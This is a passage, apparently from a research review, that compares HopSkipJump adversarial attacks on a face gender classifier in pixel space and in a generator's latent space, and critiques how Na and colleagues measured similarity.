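Na and colleagues found a crossing of this kind, but with the number of queries in place of distance. They ran HopSkipJump both in pixel space and in the latent space of a face generator. This search uses only the classifier's predicted label. It starts from an image that already gets the attacker's target label, then moves towards the source photograph while keeping that label. Every attempt therefore succeeds, and the attacks differ in how similar the result is to the source.

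For a gender classifier, the latent search scored 0.769 on a similarity measure after 500 queries, compared with 0.546 for the pixel search. It still led after 5,000 queries, by 0.821 to 0.780. The pixel search led by 0.840 to 0.824 after 10,000 queries and by 0.886 to 0.828 after 20,000.

Using the same search in pixel and latent space is a good design because it removes most other differences between the attacks. But Na and colleagues compared the latent results with the reconstructed source image and the pixel results with the original photograph. They also kept only photographs whose reconstructions got the same label as the originals. Comparing both sets of results with the original photograph would probably lower the latent scores, so the pixel search might start to outscore the latent search after fewer queries.
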